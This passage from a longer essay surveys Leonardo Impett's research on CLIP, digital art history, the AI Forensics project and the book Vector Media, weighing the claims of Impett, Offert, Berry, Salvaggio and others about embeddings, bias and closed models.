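Impett and Offert infer that CLIP represents Paris as a city of landmarks and Haussmann's boulevards, an image shaped by tourism and national identity. They call this a "mental image" in the preprint and a "vector imaginary" in the journal version, a term that avoids suggesting that CLIP has a mind.

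The second experiment used 1,000 pictures from the Art Institute of Chicago. Impett and Offert used 2D CLIP, a free browser-based tool, to plot each picture by its similarity to "naked" on one axis and "nude" on the other. They chose these words because critics have long argued about the difference between them. Kenneth Clark (1956) associated nakedness with embarrassment and the nude with a balanced and confident body. Berger replied that a body becomes a nude only when somebody looks at it as an object.

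The points fell close to a diagonal line, as one would expect of near-synonyms, so the small departures from it are the most interesting. Jules Joseph Lefebvre's reclining *Odalisque* was clearly more nude than naked, like many other seated or reclining women. Ferdinand Hodler's *Day (Truth)*, which shows a woman facing the viewer with her arms outstretched, was more naked, although she seems to fit Clark's description of the nude. The classical male statues were also more naked, including a Hercules after Lysippos, whom Clark credited with some of the finest nudes in art. Alfred Stieglitz's photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe's torso scored highest on both axes.

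### Reading the model and the collection together

Impett and Offert conclude from this work that anyone who studies pictures with such a model must also, at least in part, study the model. Each score depends on both the pictures and the model, and it is impossible to tell from a single score how much each contributed.

The pictures in the Paris experiment were selected using a regular grid, and all of them show Paris, so the unevenness in their scores must come from what CLIP associates with the word "Paris". It is less clear that this unevenness amounts to an ideology. A car park beside a block of flats could be in many cities, so a low score may reflect only that the picture is poor evidence of Paris. Scoring street views of Lyon and Bucharest against the same phrase would help to distinguish the two explanations. If boulevards there also scored higher than the outskirts of Paris, CLIP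 would be matching a stereotype.

The Chicago experiment has no such control. The museum's curators chose the pictures, OpenAI has not published the training data, and there is no fact about which bodies are really nude. The preprint nevertheless stated that CLIP's nude is gendered and also depends on the medium. The results can't separate the effects of gender and medium, because the unclothed men in the sample were mostly sculptures, apart from those in paintings with women. CLIP also rated one of the female sculptures, a copy of the Aphrodite of Knidos, as more naked than nude, which suggests that marble mattered more than sex. An even simpler possibility is that CLIP, which learned from captions, associates "nude" with paintings because "reclining nude" and "seated nude" are common titles for them. The journal version is more careful. It says that the nude "seems" gendered, presents the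 point about medium as a question, and leaves open how much the experiment reveals about Chicago and how much about CLIP.

The rule is sound for measurement. A historian who used CLIP to claim that nudes became more common after 1850 would be making a claim about which images CLIP matches to the word "nude" as well as about painting. Searching is different, because a historian who uses CLIP to find a forgotten drawing after Velázquez can look at the drawing itself, and the discovery stands however it was made. How CLIP matches images to words matters again only if the historian concludes that there are no other such drawings, since CLIP may have missed them.

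In the same year, Sonja Drimmer and Christopher Nygren, historians of medieval and Italian Renaissance art, urged their colleagues to slow down. In *Art History and AI*, Drimmer and Nygren (2023) set out ten axioms for such research. They argue that AI will reinforce existing hierarchies, because museums have spent most of their money on a narrow band of European art and that is where the data are. They also hold that an argument based on digital images is at most an argument about the images, never about the works. The "Mondrian" search supports this point, since the colour card belongs to the photograph, not to the object beside it. They advise art historians who do not understand the statistics inside a model to be wary of strong conclusions.

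Impett and Offert cite the axioms, accept the charge of bias, and make that bias their subject. The objection that CLIP has absorbed a narrow Western canon then becomes a finding about CLIP, and the limits of digital images matter less because CLIP learned from images on the web. This is a good but partial answer. It doesn't address the advice about strong conclusions, which applies even more when the model is the subject and its training data are secret. Drimmer and Nygren also ask whether some research should happen at all, since it can lend prestige to surveillance technology, and an experiment on CLIP doesn't settle that question.

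Impett and Offert also answered a slightly different question from Drucker's. She wanted computation to change how scholars understand works of art, but their strongest result concerns a neural network. They admit in the journal version that they have not produced the "dramatic" demonstration she called for. They write that they had wanted digital art history and that what they got is not what they expected.

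### Drawn objects and closed models

Impett (2024) restates the case in *Digital Art History as Critical AI*, a short invited article for *The Art Bulletin*. He returns to Bredekamp's remark about van Gogh's chair and allows that Bredekamp had a point. Programs designed for photographs often fail on other kinds of picture, a difficulty computer scientists call the cross-depiction problem. The accuracy of ResNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2015, falls by more than half when recognising objects in drawings, while CLIP's falls by 16%. Impett attributes CLIP's smaller drop partly to its training data, which are more varied, less exclusively photographic and twenty-five times larger.

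The percentages seem to come from the tests that OpenAI published with CLIP in 2021. Both networks correctly named 76.2% of photographs, but ResNet named only 25.2% of sketches and CLIP 60.2%. CLIP's drop of 16 is therefore in percentage points. In relative terms, CLIP lost about a fifth of its accuracy and ResNet two thirds. The improvement is real, but the sketches showed everyday things, so the task was still object recognition. Impett acknowledged that a decade of machine vision had produced a "small trickle" of art-historical work, which had struggled to make any impact on the rest of the discipline.

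All these results describe a 2021 model. Chatbots now accept pictures and discuss them at length, so CLIP's inability to explain its own associations is no longer a limit of AI in general. The dispute among scholars has lasted longer. In *Computational Formalism*, a review of Amanda Wasielewski's book of the same name, Stork (2025) calls some computational studies of art "rather ham-fisted" and treats the field as a kind of connoisseurship, distinct from the digital humanities. In *Attributes, Objects, Poses, Scenes and Bias*, a retrospective talk, Bell (2026) began with Bredekamp's chair, then gave another art historian's 2011 verdict that people had tried all this in the 1980s and it didn't work.

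The most useful advance on the Chicago experiment is Taylor and colleagues' 2026 audit of the aesthetics predictor built on CLIP. They had traced the predictor's training data, so they could connect a preference to its probable source, which Impett and Offert could not do.

Impett has also turned to training data, in a chapter on an "iconology of AI" in *Artificial Intelligence and Art History*, edited by Brown. In *They are locking the black boxes*, Impett (2025) uses CLIP again to show that AI models have historically specific ways of seeing, and warns that newer systems are increasingly closed to this kind of study. Two scholars could compute 10,000 scores for Paris and put their tools online because OpenAI had released CLIP for anyone to download. A company that offers only a chat window does not give researchers the embeddings they need for such work.

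## AI Forensics, Vector Media and the research group in Rome, 2022 to 2026

Impett belonged to the consortium behind AI Forensics, a project to build tools for researchers who want to look inside vision models. It ran from July 2022 to December 2025 with money from the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder. KIM HfG Karlsruhe, the research group that coordinated the project, announced a grant of €1.4 million, but the foundation's own record, *AI Forensics*, lists €1,283,800. Matteo Pasquinelli, who has written a social history of AI, led the Karlsruhe group. The other partners were Claude Draude at Kassel, Noura Al Moubayed at Durham, Offert at Santa Barbara and Impett at Cambridge.

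They planned to study datasets too large to look through by hand, the models trained on them, and how people use those models. According to Cambridge Digital Humanities' *Accountability through Interpretability in Visual AI Systems*, the Cambridge team worked chiefly on datasets and models. It proposed to apply the methods of digital art history to the collections that computer scientists use for training.

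The project's website, AI Forensics, lists tools for exploring models and case studies on face recognition, humanitarian aid, medicine and education. It also lists a paper, not by Impett, on ITDA (Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations), a method for interpreting large language models.

### Neural wiring

Impett's own case study was "Scopic regimes of neural wiring". In visual studies, a scopic regime is a way of seeing that belongs to a particular time and culture. In his statement for AI Forensics, Impett starts from the usual division of human sight into a natural part, the wiring of the eye and brain, and a cultural part, what people learn from experience, language, class and gender. Critics who apply this division to machines look for culture in the training data, because the data are the nearest thing a machine has to visual experience. Impett objects that engineers designed the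 machine's wiring, so it may carry cultural assumptions too.

He lists the parts he wants to examine, including max-pooling, skip-connections, dropout and attention layers. Suppose a network has measured how strongly a vertical edge appears at each point of a picture. Max-pooling, which engineers chose before the network processed any pictures, divides these measurements into small blocks and keeps only the largest number in each, so a block containing 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 becomes 0.9. The result shows that the block contains an edge, but not exactly where. This is useful for naming objects, because a dog is still a dog if it moves a few pixels to the left, but less useful for Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, where much depends on the small gap between two fingers.

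Impett's main example is a network trained only on fractals, which are geometric patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales and that a program can generate from a formula. He argues that training on fractals can produce a workable vision algorithm without any pictures from the outside world, and that the algorithm obviously still has a way of seeing.

He cites no experiment. If such a network works, it shows that a way of seeing need not come from photographs and the people who labelled them, but not that it comes from the wiring, because fractals are training data too. Somebody chose the formulas, and the patterns have strong regularities, such as fine detail at every scale, which the network may have learned. Using the network to name chairs and dogs also requires pictures of both, to show which embeddings belong to which.

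A better test would be to train two differently wired networks on the same fractals, several times each from different random starting weights, and compare which pictures each treats as similar. A consistent difference would have to come from the design. Maja Bak Herrie, an aesthetics scholar at Aarhus University, compared two existing designs at AIsthesis' 2025 session *Aesthetics of Vector Media*. Convolutional networks build up a picture from small local features. Vision transformers, which engineers adapted from language processing, cut a picture into patches and process them as a sequence. Herrie argues that this difference has aesthetic consequences, although engineers usually discuss only its effect on performance. Her abstract supports Impett's general point but includes no measurements.

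Eryk Salvaggio, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge and a member of Impett's group in Rome, has applied the same approach to a working system. In *The Market in the Model*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the original purpose of each component of latent diffusion, the 2021 design behind Stable Diffusion. Latent diffusion compresses pictures into a code, learns to remove random noise from that code, and decodes the result into a new picture. The engineers took one component from an earlier program called pix2pix. During training, it checks whether each window of 70 by 70 pixels looks real. Another measures how closely a decoded picture resembles the original, using a standard its designers had built with ImageNet. The part that removes the noise came from medical imaging, where researchers used it to outline cells and tumours.

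The history is informative, but Salvaggio goes too far in concluding that the generated pictures inherit a "medical gaze". A component's first use does not determine what it does after engineers retrain it on millions of web images. The ImageNet standard also complicates Impett's distinction, because it is a piece of wiring made from training data.

### *Vector Media*

Impett and Offert developed the argument about wiring into a short book, *Vector Media*, which the University of Minnesota Press published on 28 April 2026, according to the University of Cambridge. Johanna Drucker, whose question about digital art history they had answered three years earlier, wrote the introduction. The bookseller Abbey's lists four chapters, the first of which, "Critical Technical Practice", takes its title from Philip Agre.

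Agre held that AI is "philosophy underneath". Impett and Offert agree in *Vector Media* (2025), a talk in Venice based on the book, but they look for the philosophy in the history of embedding rather than in the famous thought experiments of Alan Turing and John Searle. They describe this history as a long series of attempts to compress knowledge, from the vector mathematics of the nineteenth century through the computational biology of the 1980s to models such as CLIP. Before publication, they sent the book to David M. Berry, who wrote *The Philosophy of Software*. In *The Vector Medium* (2026), Berry names the mathematician Hermann Grassmann and the neuroscientist Horace Barlow as two stages in the history of embedding.

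Impett and Offert argue that from the 1990s computer scientists began to treat embeddings as a way of producing knowledge as well as storing it. According to Impett and Offert, the computer scientists themselves described this development as a post-structuralist turn, after the French theorists for whom a word's meaning depends on its unsettled relations to other words. The best-known example of producing knowledge with embeddings is an analogy between words. If each embedding had only two numbers, "man" might be (1, 1), "woman" (1, 4) and "king" (5, 1). Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (5, 4), and the nearest word to that point should be "queen", even though nobody included the analogy in the program's training. In practice, programs usually rule out the three starting words, because otherwise the nearest word may well be "king" again.

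The second chapter is "Machine Bildwissenschaft". *Bildwissenschaft* is a German tradition of studying images of every kind, including diagrams and advertisements as well as art. Impett gave the same title to a one-day conference in May 2025. AI Forensics' *Machine Bildwissenschaft* (2025) describes the conference as combining digital art history with critical AI studies, research that treats AI systems as historical, cultural and political objects.

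ImageNet shows why a dataset might need this kind of attention. In the Venice talk, Impett and Offert observe that it presents the world as a collection of single, factory-made consumer goods. Adding photographs from more countries would vary the goods, but each picture would still have to be labelled with the name of one thing, which does not work very well for a quarrel or a funeral.

### Bias in the representation

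Most criticism of biased AI concerns the training data or the output. In *There Is No Generative AI*, a talk at Aarhus, Impett (2025) calls bias inevitable and also locates it in "the very logic underlying representation". In a Pittsburgh lecture that appears on the project's website as AI Forensics' *Vector Media* (2025), Offert drew the political conclusion that adding or removing data is not enough to achieve algorithmic justice, and that critics also have to analyse how models transform their input.

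Cosine similarity illustrates the claim, because it gives the same result in either direction. Richard Hamilton's *Picasso's Meninas* refers to Velázquez's painting, which doesn't refer to Hamilton's, yet their similarity score is the same whichever is compared to the other. More training data couldn't change this, because it follows from the formula. In Berry's example from philosophy, "Hegelian freedom" and "Marxian freedom" would have neighbouring embeddings because they share a topic, although the two ideas are closer to being opposed.

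These are real limits on comparing things by distance, but they don't automatically apply to a chatbot, because a large network can take embeddings as its input and calculate much more than the distances between them. Calling an embedding's omissions "inevitable" is also not very informative, since every description of a picture leaves something out, including an entry in a museum catalogue. It matters more which omissions harm somebody or mislead a historian. On that question, the evidence about datasets, such as Taylor and colleagues' audit, is still much stronger than the evidence about wiring, for which Impett and Offert offer no comparable measurement.

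### One medium or several

The third chapter, which shares the book's title, treats vector space as a medium. Impett argued in Aarhus that earlier media technologies created new formats or imitated old ones, whereas neural networks dissolve all formats into a space where anything can be compared with anything else. Berry, who had reached a similar view in his own work, contrasts this space with ordinary digital files. A photograph and a song on a hard disk are both strings of bits, but they remain separate formats. CLIP's embeddings let someone find the photograph by typing a sentence, which the bits alone do not allow.

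"Dissolve" is a strong word for this. When a museum uses CLIP to search its collection, the photographs remain and the embeddings index them. The word suits image generators better, since they produce new pictures from what they extracted from old ones and do not keep the originals as separate files.

Impett and Offert also note that different companies' models have incompatible embedding spaces, in which the same concept has different coordinates. Berry argues that this doesn't make each model a separate medium, since JPEG and PNG are also incompatible and nobody thinks they split digital photography into two media. He thinks the incompatibility makes the political situation worse, because there may be no neutral space in which to compare one company's geometry of meaning with another's.

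Both sides overstate what different coordinates prove. Applying the same rotation to every vector in a space changes the coordinates but leaves the cosines between vectors the same, so two models could give every picture different coordinates and still produce the same similarities between pictures. The important question is whether those similarities differ, which researchers can test without a neutral space. For example, they could score the same 10,000 street views of Paris with two models and compare the rankings.

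### Neural exchange value

The last chapter borrows from Karl Marx, who asked how a coat can be equal to 20 yards of linen when the two have different uses. He answered that exchange equates them by the labour each contains, regardless of their uses. Impett and Offert use the term "neural exchange value" for the value a cultural object gains by being usable as a vector, whatever its meaning or context.

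They found that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, had already cited Marx in his 1977 doctoral thesis at Edinburgh. Berry (2026) quotes the passage in *Real Abstraction Without Exchange*. Hinton needed to compare rival hypotheses about what a picture showed. He reasoned that goods must share some essence for people to set prices on them, and that hypotheses must likewise share a property for a program to score them. "The obvious candidate is probability," he wrote.

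Berry concludes that the logic of exchange was already part of the design of today's AI, but the passage does not support so strong a claim. Hinton was drawing an analogy about scoring hypotheses, more than forty years before CLIP. A probability is also a single number, like a price, whereas an embedding is a list of hundreds of numbers, none of which measures how much anything is worth.

The analogy fits CLIP's training better than its finished embeddings. For each picture, the training program turns the cosines with all the captions in the batch into shares that add up to 1. If *s*ᵢ is the cosine with caption *i*, that caption's share is

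*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*t*) / (exp(*s*₁/*t*) + … + exp(*s*ₙ/*t*))

where *t* is a positive number that controls how strongly the best match dominates. With two captions at 0.3 and 0.2, and *t* at 0.1, the shares are about 73% and 27%. Training then increases the share of the correct caption at the expense of the others. Here the captions do compete on a common scale of probability, much as Hinton wanted his hypotheses to.

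The Marxist philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel argued that abstract thought grew out of trade, because buyers and sellers have to ignore what goods are to agree on a price. Another difficulty is that an encoder, the part of a network that produces embeddings, abstracts without any traders. Berry accepts this and thinks the social relation survives in the design, but he relies on the passage from Hinton to support that claim.

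Salvaggio tries to make the term more precise with the example of a photograph of a dog. Its owner posts it to show other people how cute the dog is, which gives it social exchange value. A model uses it to help fix the position of dogs among other images, which gives it neural exchange value. Its commodity value is what somebody would pay for it. Salvaggio insists that neural exchange value and commodity value are different, because AI companies sell access to a model, not the vectors inside it. He warns that critics who rely on copyright treat pictures as property and forget that many people posted them simply to communicate. Impett is less careful in his abstract for the Aarhus talk, where he calls cultural objects "commodities in a new neural economy".

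The term describes comparability well but value rather poorly, because a bare embedding places a picture near some pictures and far from others without ranking any of them. The LAION predictor comes closer to assigning value, because it reduces an embedding to a single score. Impett had worked on very similar scoring as an intern in Cairo.

Neither of these readers is fully independent. Salvaggio belongs to Impett's group, and Berry thanks Impett for comments on *The Vector Medium*.

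### Machine Visual Culture

Impett's research group in Rome has two aims, according to the Bibliotheca Hertziana's *Machine Visual Culture*. Its members study AI as part of the history of art by examining the cultural assumptions in datasets and network designs. They also use AI to study art and visual culture on a larger scale, while questioning the tools they use.

The Bibliotheca Hertziana's list of members for the *Max-Planck-Forschungsgruppe Impett* has changed over time. One version includes Valentine Bernasconi, who worked with Impett on painted hands and now studies AI embodiment, hallucinations and painting; Giulia Flenghi, who works on world models; and Violaine Boutet de Monvel, who is comparing recursive forms from the avant-gardes to generative AI. Another includes Boutet de Monvel, Ellen Charlesworth, who studies absence in cultural collections, and Sebastian Rozenberg, who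 asks whether vector space is a medium or an object for the people who experience its images. Most of these projects seem closer to the first aim than to the second.

In his 2025 report on closed models, Impett traces critical questions about AI to the work of artists. He writes that models such as CLIP form their own "optical strata". The phrase recalls the Swiss art historian Heinrich Wölfflin, who wrote in 1915 that seeing itself has a history and that art historians must uncover its layers. For Impett, then, the humanities already have a tradition suited to studying AI but need new methods because companies are closing their models. His talk abstracts, his project statement and the summary of the 2025 report do not discuss alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), catastrophic risk or regulation.

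His warning about closed models needs some qualification because, as Berry notes, Meta and DeepSeek have released the weights of some of their models. Berry does not regard this as real openness, because the training data and the means of producing such models remain private and the companies can stop releasing weights at any time. But Impett's kind of research depends more on the weights than on the data, and the Paris experiment needed only the weights.
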